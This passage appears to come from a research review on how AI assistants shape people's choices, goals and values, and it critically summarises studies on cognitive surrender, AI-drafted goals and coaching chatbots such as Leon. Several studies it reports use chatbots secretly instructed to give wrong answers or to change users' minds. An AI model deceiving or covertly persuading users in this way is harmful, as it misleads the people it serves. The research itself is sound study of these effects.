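Suppose Dana would give a score of 9 to a six-month trial in the new city, 8 to teaching, 6 to taking the job permanently and 5 to staying put. She chooses the trial if she thinks of all four options. If the trial never occurs to her and nobody mentions it, she chooses teaching, even though she cares about the same things.

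In general, a person picks the option x with the highest value u(x) from the set S that she considers. If S changes, her choice can change even if u stays the same. Someone who saw only her choices might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

An assistant can improve the choice in the same way, by adding the trial to her list. So its effect depends on which options it adds and which ones she would have thought of without it.

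The diversity experiments are weaker evidence on this than they seem, because most of them compare people with one another. Nine people invented the Build-a-Breeze Castle, but each may have considered as many toys as they would have without AI. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites an earlier study in which each person's AI-assisted ideas were as varied as unaided ones, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied.

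Terwiesch and colleagues found a likely reason. When they opened a new session for every idea, the ideas became much more alike. A model can avoid repeating itself within a session, but it has no way to avoid repeating ideas it gave to other people.

Dana's list may therefore be as varied as one she would have written herself, but closer to everyone else's. This matters little if common options suit her, but more if she wants something unusual. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the students' ideas furthest from anything GPT-4 suggested appealed less to buyers. Unusual options may still be valuable to Dana, because her plan mainly has to suit her, whereas a product has to please many buyers. For example, a year of teaching on a remote island might be her best option even if a panel would rate it poorly.

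Dana could widen the list in several ways. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by deliberately varying the AI's plot ideas, and attributes the original convergence to how similar the AI's ideas were in that experiment. Terwiesch and colleagues found that ideas drawn equally from four companies' models were almost as varied as the students' ideas. But the newest model they tested was from February 2025, and *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that different models' creative output is converging. If so, asking several assistants will help less. Dana could also write her own list first, so that the assistant's ideas add to hers instead of replacing them.

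### Following wrong answers

Once Dana has her options, she has to judge what the assistant tells her about them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people, on how carefully people judge an AI's answers. The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

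In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access were also more confident overall (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

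People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and no longer reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses the AI as a tool but keeps thinking. They acknowledge that it can be sensible to defer to a system that is usually right.

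The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. A better measure is the drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points. That drop is averaged over everyone with access to the chatbot, but people opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles where it would be wrong. If the chatbot affected only those who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

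The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 31% to 46%.

However, payment and feedback also improved people's accuracy on the one puzzle they solved alone, from 42% to 64%. So although they checked the chatbot more, access to a wrong answer still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 for people without payment or feedback. The experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because participants received both or neither.

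### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline to answer when they are unsure. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following it could not improve people's answers.

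In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second experiment's unpaid groups, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the unpaid groups, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. AI therefore led people away from correct answers they would have given on their own, as well as replacing blank answers with wrong guesses.

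Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if a person thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the questions, and those with AI declined 8%. Given their accuracy, people with AI would have lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

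The payments made people consult the AI less often and answer more questions correctly when it was available. The researchers had also predicted that payments would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no reliable sign that AI access weakened it. Whether people asked for the AI's answer or saw it automatically made little difference. When it appeared automatically, people without payments declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw no AI answer.

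These participants may have been acting reasonably. They could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and an assistant that is usually right gives people a good reason to answer more often. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether a reliable AI reduces how often people decline to answer by as much. Their results show that a fluent answer can remove people's doubt even when it gives them no knowledge.

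### Taking the AI away

The displacement hypothesis predicts that people will become less able to work things out for themselves, as well as accepting wrong answers from AI on individual questions. In the closest tests of this loss of ability, people use AI for a while and then lose access to it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

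People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weaker participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The final sample included 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other group, so the groups may have differed in ability.

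The second trial fixed this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available. The difference became smaller, with the AI group solving 71% of the final questions and the group without AI solving 77% (d = 0.20). The AI group also skipped slightly more questions, 10% against 7%, but this could easily be due to chance. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found larger differences. The AI group solved 76% of the questions and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the group without AI.

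How people used the AI may also matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This fits the idea that using AI to ask questions does less harm than letting it decide, but people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access but said they did not use it solved 89%, far more than the group without access. Since neither group had help, this suggests that people who turned down the AI were different to begin with.

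Even the randomised comparison does not show that AI made anyone worse at fractions. The people without AI had just practised on eleven or twelve problems, while many in the AI group had copied answers, so the AI group may have failed to improve rather than lost ability. Some of them may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI's help. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

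Longer studies have mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide pupils instead of giving answers prevented part of the harm. In a week-long experiment with 61 students, reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), those who used ChatGPT for creative tasks performed better while they had it. Without it, on the seventh day and again a month later, their creativity returned to its original level, but their ideas remained more alike.

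*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm. Participants worked out the cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about that task unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions did not require participants to solve a new problem alone.

There is good evidence that people who get answers from AI can do worse on similar problems straight afterwards. The evidence that this effect lasts is much weaker, and none of these trials measured whether people became less able to work out what they wanted.

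### Belief offloading

Puzzles and fractions seem far from Dana's choice, but her preferences depend partly on what she believes about herself and her options. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using something external, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set out three conditions, which could apply to Dana like this:

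1. **Uptake.** The assistant tells Dana that she needs to feel useful at work, and she believes it partly because the assistant put it that way.
2. **Formation.** She begins to reason and act on the belief, perhaps by telling Luis about it and looking only at caring professions.
3. **Integration.** A year later, with the chat long forgotten, the belief still guides her decisions.

Their own example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI model where to buy groceries. It recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as belonging to a "posh" group, though her values might have led her to a cheaper shop. By contrast, they treat asking for a nearby shop with good prices and quality as ordinary cognitive offloading. A belief can also change others connected to it, so an error in a central belief about oneself could spread to many of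 them.

The concept describes how someone acquired a belief but does not establish that anything went wrong. Dana would meet all three conditions even if she had spent a month checking the assistant's remark against her experience and found it true. Guingrich and colleagues say that AI differs from ordinary human testimony because it produces and frames a belief instead of passing one on. But a good therapist also frames things in ways her client had not thought of. Deciding whether the belief is Dana's own still requires something like Christman's test. The paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate how often belief offloading happens or how long it lasts.

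### From puzzles to personal choices

Shaw and Nave could measure accuracy because their puzzles had correct answers. If the assistant tells Dana that she wants to teach and she comes to want it, researchers have no correct answer to compare her preference with. They also cannot assume that the assistant displaced an earlier preference, because people often construct preferences while choosing. The findings on accuracy therefore do not apply directly to preferences.

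They do transfer to the facts Dana's answer depends on, such as whether the contract allows remote work and how much marking teachers take home. These questions have correct answers. If she accepts a wrong answer without checking, she could choose the wrong job by her own standards, without any change in her values.

The findings on options also apply to cases like Dana's, because a person can overlook her best option whether or not anyone else could identify it. But the size of the effect in brainstorming studies does not carry over. Someone who needs an idea for a toy can take the first good one, while Dana has years of experience and a partner with ideas of his own.

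The "I don't know" experiments are harder to apply to Dana. She knows more about her own wishes than most people know about a cartoon turtle, and would probably reject an assistant's claim that she longed to be an accountant. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. Their participants may have deferred so much because they had almost no knowledge of their own to rely on. Dana is in a similar position only on questions she has no clear feeling about yet, such as whether she would enjoy running a classroom.

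On such questions, losing the willingness to say "I don't know" could harm her more than it harmed the participants, because doubt would lead her to visit a school. But doubt also has drawbacks, since the employer wants an answer by Friday and someone who has been undecided for months may benefit from a firm suggestion, even an imperfect one.

The experiments only partly support the idea that people would be much more careful with a career than with a 10-cent question. Payments alone had a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, though the sums were tiny. The change was larger among Shaw and Nave's participants when they were paid and also learned immediately whether each answer was right. Dana has far more at stake, but she may wait a year to find out whether teaching suits her, and even then she will not know how the other job would have turned out.

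The trials that withdraw AI apply least to how people form goals and preferences. They show that skipping practice hurts short-term performance at a skill that practice is known to improve. Mill thought that choosing improves with practice too, but nobody has shown that people get better at working out what they want by practicing, as they do with fractions. The skip rates are also weak evidence of how long Dana would persist with a question about her own life, because someone who skips an unpaid fraction problem loses nothing she cares about.

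## Experiments on setting personal goals with AI

Three trials from 2026 are closer to Dana's situation than the tasks involving fractions or film trivia, because participants set goals for their own lives. In one trial, a model wrote the goals. In the other two, people worked out their own goals with a chatbot that asked questions, offered examples or pointed out what was missing.

### Two theories of motivation

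The goal-setting theory of psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham gives a reason to expect AI help to work. According to the theory, specific, challenging goals improve performance more than vague ones because they direct attention, increase effort, keep people going for longer and prompt them to look for a strategy. "Start a teacher-training course by September" should therefore help Dana more than "do something useful". But in the theory, goals work this way only under certain conditions, such as the person being committed to the goal and believing that she can reach it.

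Managers and coaches often reduce the theory to the acronym SMART, for goals that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Language models are good at writing goals in this form. However, SMART is a checklist for a goal's wording, as Chi and colleagues point out, and it leaves out much of what makes people pursue a goal.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, focuses more on why a person pursues a goal. In this theory, people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing and do not feel pushed into it from outside, even if the goal came from someone else. A patient whose doctor tells her to walk every day may at first obey reluctantly and later come to value the walks, which Deci and Ryan call internalisation. Dana could internalise a goal that an AI wrote in the same way, so under this theory the effect of drafting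 depends on whether she does.

### Retyping an AI's goals

Chi and colleagues recruited 470 American adults in early 2026, none of whom had yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about where their time and energy had gone in the past year, and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long, in a text box that blocked pasting. For the other group, GPT-5.2 used what each person had written to draft three SMART goals in the first person, which the participants then retyped.

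A second model scored the quality of all the goals against the SMART criteria. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. The table shows the average results. A positive effect size means that people who wrote their own goals scored higher.

| Measure | Own goals | AI's goals | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
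| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Goal "reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of success (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Expected difficulty (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity about what the goal requires (1 to 7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 (could be chance) |

The AI's goals were much better by the textbook standard, but people wanted them less. People also did not find them reliably clearer, although the goals contained more numbers and dates.

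Ownership scores varied widely around the average in the AI group, with a standard deviation of 1.90, compared with 0.86 in the other group. The AI group's scores were about as variable as if they had been spread evenly over the whole scale, so some people must have felt that the AI's goals were fully theirs, while others felt almost no connection to them.

Two weeks later, 332 people came back, in similar proportions from both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken a concrete step towards at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's goals. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately.

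Ownership of the AI's goals had barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.23, so on average people had not begun to internalise them. Commitment fell by 0.41 points among people who had written their own goals and by only 0.05 in the AI group. Chi and colleagues say the drop was smaller in the AI group because commitment was already low, but a score of about 4.5 out of 7 could have fallen much further. A simpler explanation is that people lost some of their New Year enthusiasm for goals they had written themselves. Their commitment was still much higher than the AI group's, at 5.67 against 4.35.

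### Ownership or a poor fit

Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether loss of ownership explained these differences. When they held ownership constant, most or all of the AI group's disadvantage in commitment, confidence and importance (whether a goal reflected what the person truly wanted) disappeared. The goals' SMART scores explained none of this disadvantage. Ownership accounted for 32% of the difference in action, though the margin of error only just excluded zero.

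The result for action is smaller than the others but more informative. The ownership questionnaire measures whether people feel a strong personal connection to their goals, and the importance question measures whether each goal reflects what they truly want. Someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other, so it isn't surprising that ownership "explains" importance. Taking a step towards a goal two weeks later is a behaviour, so it overlaps less with the ownership questionnaire. But the researchers did not randomise ownership, so even the 32% could partly reflect something else, such as how well the goals suited people.

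A serious alternative explanation is that the model's goals fit people less well. GPT-5.2 had only a short text about each person's past year, written under instructions that did not mention goals. People who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves. Suppose Dana had written about her exhausting commute and a colleague she had enjoyed training. The model might have given her the goals of cycling to work twice a week and mentoring one more colleague by June. These are sensible, but neither is about teaching, which she had not mentioned. If she then said that the goals didn't reflect what she truly wanted, she would be right, and the model's lack of information would be as much the reason as her not having written them. Chi and colleagues accept that an assistant with access to a person's history and values might write goals that feel more like that person's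 own.

People who chose their own goals may also have acted on them more partly because the goals fit them better. They could pick something they had already started or could begin that week. The researchers screened out people with New Year's resolutions, but not people with projects under way.

The trial probably overstates the downsides of AI drafting in ordinary use, since participants could not edit or reject the AI's goals. Dana would tell the assistant that she hates cycling and ask for something else. Participants also had not asked for a draft, and people who do may mind it less. Chi and colleagues argue that making the AI group retype the goals worked against their hypothesis, because it required some effort. That may be true, but copying out instructions for one's own life could also feel like following an order.

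The figures for action are self-reported, and people who had written their own goals may have felt more pressure to say they had acted on them. The trial also had no group without goals, so it shows that people did better with their own goals than with the AI's, but not that the AI's goals did any harm. Nearly half of the AI group acted on at least two goals, and some of them might have done less without any.

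Chi and colleagues estimated that people low in self-efficacy, the general belief that one can manage what one sets out to do, lost more commitment through feeling less ownership of their goals. The loss was 1.57 points out of 7 for someone one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy, compared with 1.01 for someone one standard deviation above. They find this troubling because they expect unsure people to ask AI for help most often, but they base that expectation on general research on self-efficacy, not on data about who asks assistants for goals. Self-efficacy also made only a modest difference, since people high in it lost a good deal of ownership too.

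### A career coach called Leon

Schimpf and colleagues tested Leon, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that mainly asked questions. It talked to employed adults in Britain and the United States about their background, their priorities and what gave them energy. It then helped them set three goals for the coming month. The average conversation took 22 minutes and 49 messages. A second group answered written questions on similar topics, including one that asked them to separate what they wanted from what they thought they should want. A third group entered goals without support.

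The researchers randomised 517 people, of whom 323 completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. After two weeks, these participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 without support. Leon's advantage was statistically significant over no support (d = 0.33, p = 0.016) but not over the questionnaire (d = 0.08, p = 0.54).

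The second result leaves open whether Leon and the questionnaire were equally good. The difference was 0.11 points in Leon's favor, with a standard error of 0.185. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.48 points, or a d of roughly −0.2 to 0.35. The interval excludes a medium-sized advantage for Leon (d = 0.5), but it includes an advantage as large as the one Leon had over no support, as well as a slight advantage for the questionnaire.

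The heavy dropout from the questionnaire group may have hidden some of Leon's benefit. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, and patient people may make more progress on goals anyway. In the group with no support, 24 of the 105 people had not written down their goals, while all of Leon's users had, so part of Leon's benefit over no support could come from writing goals down.

#### Feeling answerable

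People who talked to Leon felt more accountable for their goals than people who filled in the questionnaire (d = 0.43) or had no support (d = 0.68). Leon told them it would check in later, and people often respond socially to machines that use ordinary language. After two weeks, however, Leon's users felt hardly more accountable than the questionnaire group.

In Schimpf and colleagues' mediation analysis, feelings of accountability statistically explained all of Leon's small advantage over the questionnaire, though the trial had not established that this advantage existed. People who would recommend Leon to a friend also tended to feel more accountable and report more progress, so a good impression of Leon could have raised both ratings.

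Even if accountability explains why Leon helped, it gives little support to the clarifying hypothesis. If Dana visits a school because she expects Leon to ask about it, the visit may teach her something. But the same expectation would just as readily get her to go to a job interview she did not care about.

#### Whose reasons

The clarifying hypothesis predicts that a good conversation will help people choose goals that rest on their own interests and values, but Leon did not measurably do this. Self-concordance averaged 2.04 with Leon, 1.92 with the questionnaire and 1.76 without support. These averages leave room for improvement on a scale that goes up to 8, although the researchers suggest there was little because everyone had chosen their own goals. Again, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Based on the reported standard error, the data are compatible with a d between about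 −0.2 and 0.3 for Leon compared with the questionnaire.

Self-concordance did not predict progress either. This result fits poorly with self-determination theory, though the theory is mostly about keeping up effort over months, and this trial lasted two weeks.

The conversations changed what people set goals about. The researchers had told Leon to help with careers, but to follow the user's lead if something else mattered more. Of the goals people set with Leon, 40% had nothing to do with careers, and many were about fitness or money. The share was 11% with the questionnaire and 13% without support. This difference could be the best sign of clarification in the trial. Someone like Dana might start by talking about promotion and realize that she mostly wants her evenings back. But people may also have just drifted off topic during a long, friendly chat.

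Leon's users with at least one such goal had higher self-concordance than those with only career goals (2.39 against 1.37), which seems to favor the first reading. The questionnaire group showed the same pattern, but people without support showed the opposite. People also chose their own goal topics, so the comparison is too weak to decide between the readings.

### Better plans and weaker intentions

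An earlier trial tested which features of the chatbot helped. In December 2024, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2026) randomly assigned people in Britain to one of five versions, and they analysed the results for 543 of them. Everyone set one goal and planned how to act on it. The researchers wanted each plan to be an implementation intention, which ties an action to a cue, as in "When I get home on Monday, I will phone the school."

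The simplest version worked like a form that explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people type. The guidance version took them through the same task in small, scripted steps. A third version added three examples at each step, which GPT-4o adapted to what the person had written. The feedback version gave no examples but prompted people for anything missing. If Dana wrote that she wanted to visit a school, it might prompt her to add exactly when she would go. The full version combined the guidance, examples and feedback.

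The table gives the averages. Independent coders rated goal specificity and plan quality from 0 to 4. Participants rated their own commitment from 1 to 5 and their intention to carry out the plan.

| Version | Specific goal | Plan quality | Commitment | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
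| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance improved goals and plans without any AI, and feedback improved them much more. Adding suggestions to guidance brought no further improvement. We can learn little from this about the kind of suggestion that might matter most to Dana, because people named their goal before they saw the examples. The chatbot could suggest ways to train for a marathon, but not that someone might prefer to learn the piano.

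None of this made people more committed to their goals. Their intention to act was about half a standard deviation weaker after using the full version of the chatbot than after using the form. Average commitment was also lower with every chatbot than with the form, but the difference between the full version and the form was not statistically reliable.

Schimpf and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker intentions. People may have felt the chatbot was taking over, which fits the displacement hypothesis. Or having to say when, where and how they would act may have helped them see what the goal would require, which would be a kind of clarification. If Dana planned her first term as a trainee teacher hour by hour, she might lose some of her eagerness but would be better informed. The trial's results do not show which explanation is right, because the researchers measured everything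 straight after the chat. A follow-up could have shown whether people dropped goals that did not suit them or neglected ones that did.

The researchers also think the chatbot may have started too late, because it helped people sharpen whatever goal they brought without first asking whether it was the right one. Leon, which spent most of the conversation on people's lives and priorities, did not noticeably reduce commitment. But the two trials used different models, tasks and questions, so the order of the conversation is only one possible reason for the difference in commitment.

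### Software that picks a goal

*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 259 participants. One group entered at least five of their own goals, broke them into milestones, and estimated how valuable each goal was and how many hours it would take. A planning algorithm then told them which goal to work on first. A second group received a random recommendation from their own list, and a third used no software and named their most important goal themselves.

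People who chose for themselves were more motivated to pursue their goal than people given the algorithm's choice, with median ratings of 8 and 6.3 out of 10. Their goals also had higher self-concordance, and they planned to spend a median of 8 hours on the goal in the following week, compared with 2.

However, the algorithm chose goals poorly. Participants rated its choices as less useful and less interesting than random ones. It favoured goals with the most estimated value per hour. Suppose Dana gave training as a teacher a value of 100 and estimated that it would take 1,500 hours, while tidying the flat had a value of 5 and would take 3 hours. Tidying would have 25 times as much value per hour, so the algorithm would choose it. Small tasks also take less time, which explains at least some of the difference in planned hours.

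The more telling result is that random recommendations motivated people about as little as the algorithm's did, with a median of 6. These people had written every goal on the list themselves, so having written a goal was not enough to keep them motivated. But their motivation may also have been lower because they were given goals that mattered less to them. People who chose for themselves rated their top goal, while the others rated whichever goal the software gave them, and almost everyone is less motivated by a lower priority. To isolate the effect of being told what to do, the researchers would have needed to look at cases where the software recommended the goal the person had already ranked first.

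### Coaching that lasts longer

In *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues followed business school students for ten months. Their chatbot, Vici, used scripted conversations to ask students whether their goals were important and realistic, help them commit to actions, and check on their progress. An earlier trial had given similar students six hour-long sessions with professional human coaches. Both trials had control groups without coaching.

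The students rated their success on each goal and its difficulty, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. Over the ten months, the average score rose from 26 to 41 with Vici and from 28 to 41 with human coaches. It rose from 27 to 35 in Vici's control group and from 26 to 38 in the human coaches' control group.

A chatbot that could not process much of what students told it apparently did about as well as a trained coach. The researchers think this was because it always asked about progress and was always available, which would fit the finding about accountability in Leon's case. But the two trials took place in different years, the second partly during the pandemic. The analysis also left out everyone who missed a survey, about a third of the 478 students. Students who used Vici more often improved more, but this could be because keen students both used it more and worked harder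 on their goals.

A more recent paper, *Bloom* (2025), describes a four-week trial of an exercise app built by Matthew Jörke and colleagues at Stanford University. The app's coach, Beebo, used a language model to ask people about their aims and past attempts, then proposed a weekly plan that people could change. Half of the 54 participants used the same app without any language model. Exercise increased by about the same amount in both groups. People with the coach reported enjoying exercise more, feeling more confident and having more control over their goals.

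Those last findings are among the few to suggest that an assistant can strengthen people's sense that their goals are their own, although the control app was already good, which made an improvement harder to show. The lack of extra exercise is weaker evidence, because a trial with such small groups would miss an effect as large as Leon's advantage over no support about four times out of five.

Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* describes a team's effort to build a coach that asked questions before giving advice. An ordinary model told to conduct the interview wandered off topic, gave unwanted advice and made assumptions about what people wanted. The team eventually used one AI agent to choose a conversational move, such as an open question, and another to write the reply. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant to interview them may therefore get more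 suggestions and drafting than they wanted.

### Comparing the kinds of help

The trials of AI coaching and AI drafting used different comparisons, so their results don't establish that coaching works and drafting backfires. Leon, the AI coach, did better than no support but did not beat a questionnaire. The AI's drafts did worse than a task similar to that questionnaire, in which people reflected in writing and then wrote their own goals.

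AI questioning and AI drafting can be roughly compared by measuring each against written reflection after which people set their own goals. People questioned by an AI made about as much progress as those who reflected in writing, although the effect could be somewhat better or worse. People whose goals were drafted by an AI felt much less ownership of them and acted on them less. Questioning therefore still did better than drafting in this fairer comparison, although no trial has tested the two side by side.

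The effects of having an AI suggest or decide on a goal are harder to judge from these experiments. The suggestions in the chatbot trial came too late to change which goal people chose, and the algorithm in Lieder and colleagues' experiment recommended poor goals. A well-informed assistant that told Dana to pursue the goal she already cared about most might not harm her motivation.

GPT-5.2's goals, Leon's goals and the goals that people wrote with feedback were all more specific than the alternatives, but people did not become more committed in any of these trials. This is consistent with goal-setting theory, which has always treated commitment as a condition for goals to work. The results suggest that an assistant can make a goal more specific, which is the easiest quality to score, while leaving the person's reasons for pursuing it unchanged or weakening them.

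The trials' outcome measures also limit what we can learn from them about what people want. Progress and action are good outcomes only if the goal is worth the effort. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about work, where finding a more important goal may be a success even if people complete fewer of their goals. If a conversation led Dana to drop her plan for a promotion after a week, her case would probably count as a failure in both of the 2026 trials that followed up with participants.

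### Editing the draft

Molinaro and colleagues recommend a compromise in which AI systems propose and revise possible goals while people shape them and decide which to endorse. They cite Chi and colleagues' trial as a reason to keep people involved. To support involving the AI, they cite an earlier study in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. They have not tested whether this design preserves motivation.

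Chi and colleagues are more definite, and recommend that the person write the first draft and the AI then refine it. They argue that people invest themselves in a goal, come to understand it and exercise control over it while writing the first draft, so an AI can edit afterwards without taking these away. Their trial did not test this. The feedback chatbot comes closest, since it left the writing to the user and asked about gaps, but the researchers did not measure ownership.

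Maier and colleagues' experiment on uses for car parts provides some evidence against the recommendation to write first. People who wrote rough ideas for the assistant to rewrite felt less ownership than people who developed one of the AI's ideas by answering questions. So writing first may matter less than continuing to develop the idea oneself. But people may feel differently about a plan for their own life than about a new use for a car part.

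A trial could settle much of this by having everyone write the same reflection and then randomly assigning them to one of these conditions:

- They write their own goals and stop there.
- They write their own goals, and the AI asks about gaps while they revise.
- They write their own goals, and the AI rewrites them. They can accept, change or reject the result.
- The AI writes the goals, and they can edit or reject them.
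- The AI writes the goals, and they retype them, as in Chi and colleagues' trial.
- They set no goals.

If ownership depends on who writes the first draft, people whose goals the AI rewrote should feel nearly as much ownership as people who wrote alone, and people who edited the AI's goals should feel much less. If it depends on having the final say, both groups should feel strong ownership. If it depends on effort, the result will vary with how much of the text people change. To test the effect of effort, the researchers would have to ask some participants, chosen at random, to make substantial changes. Comparing heavy editors with light ones would not be enough, because people who dislike a draft will edit it more.

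The AI-written goals in Chi and colleagues' trial may have been less motivating because people didn't write them or because the goals didn't fit what people wanted. To test this, an experiment could have everyone first list in a few words what they most want from the coming year, then give the AI this list for only half of the people whose goals it writes. If the AI's goals are as motivating as self-written ones when it has the list, most of the loss in the trial came from poor information, and assistants with more information about their users could largely avoid it. If the loss remains, people probably need to do some of the writing themselves.

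Such a trial would have to be large. Chi and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 people per group to detect a difference of d = 0.3. Giving people a draft they can edit may reduce follow-through less than giving them one they have to copy. If 73% of people act on at least two goals they wrote themselves and 65% act on at least two goals they edited from a draft, researchers would need roughly 550 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

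A future trial should also last longer than two weeks and measure more than whether people acted on their goals. After six months, researchers could ask for evidence of action, such as a course enrolment, and ask people who had abandoned a goal whether they had lost interest or learned that it was wrong for them. They could then ask everyone to set one new goal without AI. No trial has done this yet, so none has tested whether getting AI help with goals makes people better or worse at finding later goals by themselves.

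## Experiments on whether conversations with AI move values, opinions and decisions

The goal-setting trials mostly measured how people felt about a goal and whether they acted on it. They did not test whether the assistant had changed what people cared about. Several teams have now tested this by measuring people's values, opinions or decisions after they used an AI. Some of the assistants made no recommendations, while others had secret instructions to change people's minds.

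### A chat that recommended nothing

Dana's story comes from the experiment that most resembles an ordinary conversation about a hard choice. Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults three dilemmas that real people had posted online. One was about the better-paid job in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from his family, who depend on his rent and on his care for a younger sibling. Participants wrote advice to each person and then filled in a values questionnaire.

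Only the second of the three rounds involved AI. In that round, 150 people chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The researchers split the questionnaire's 57 portraits into three sets of 19 so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. In each set, the personal-focus score is the average of seven ratings for personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus the average of ten ratings for social values (conservation and self-transcendence). The other two portraits count only towards a person's overall average.

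Suppose that before the chat Dana's ratings average 4.5 for openness to change, 3 for self-enhancement, 3.6 for conservation and 4.8 for self-transcendence. Her score is

(4 × 4.5 + 3 × 3) / 7 − (5 × 3.6 + 5 × 4.8) / 10 = 3.86 − 4.20 = −0.34.

The negative score means that she gives more weight to social values, as the average participant did at first. After the chat, she rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and everything else the same. Her score becomes 4.29 − 4.20 = +0.09, a rise of 0.43. (Subtracting her overall average first, as the researchers do, leaves the score unchanged.)

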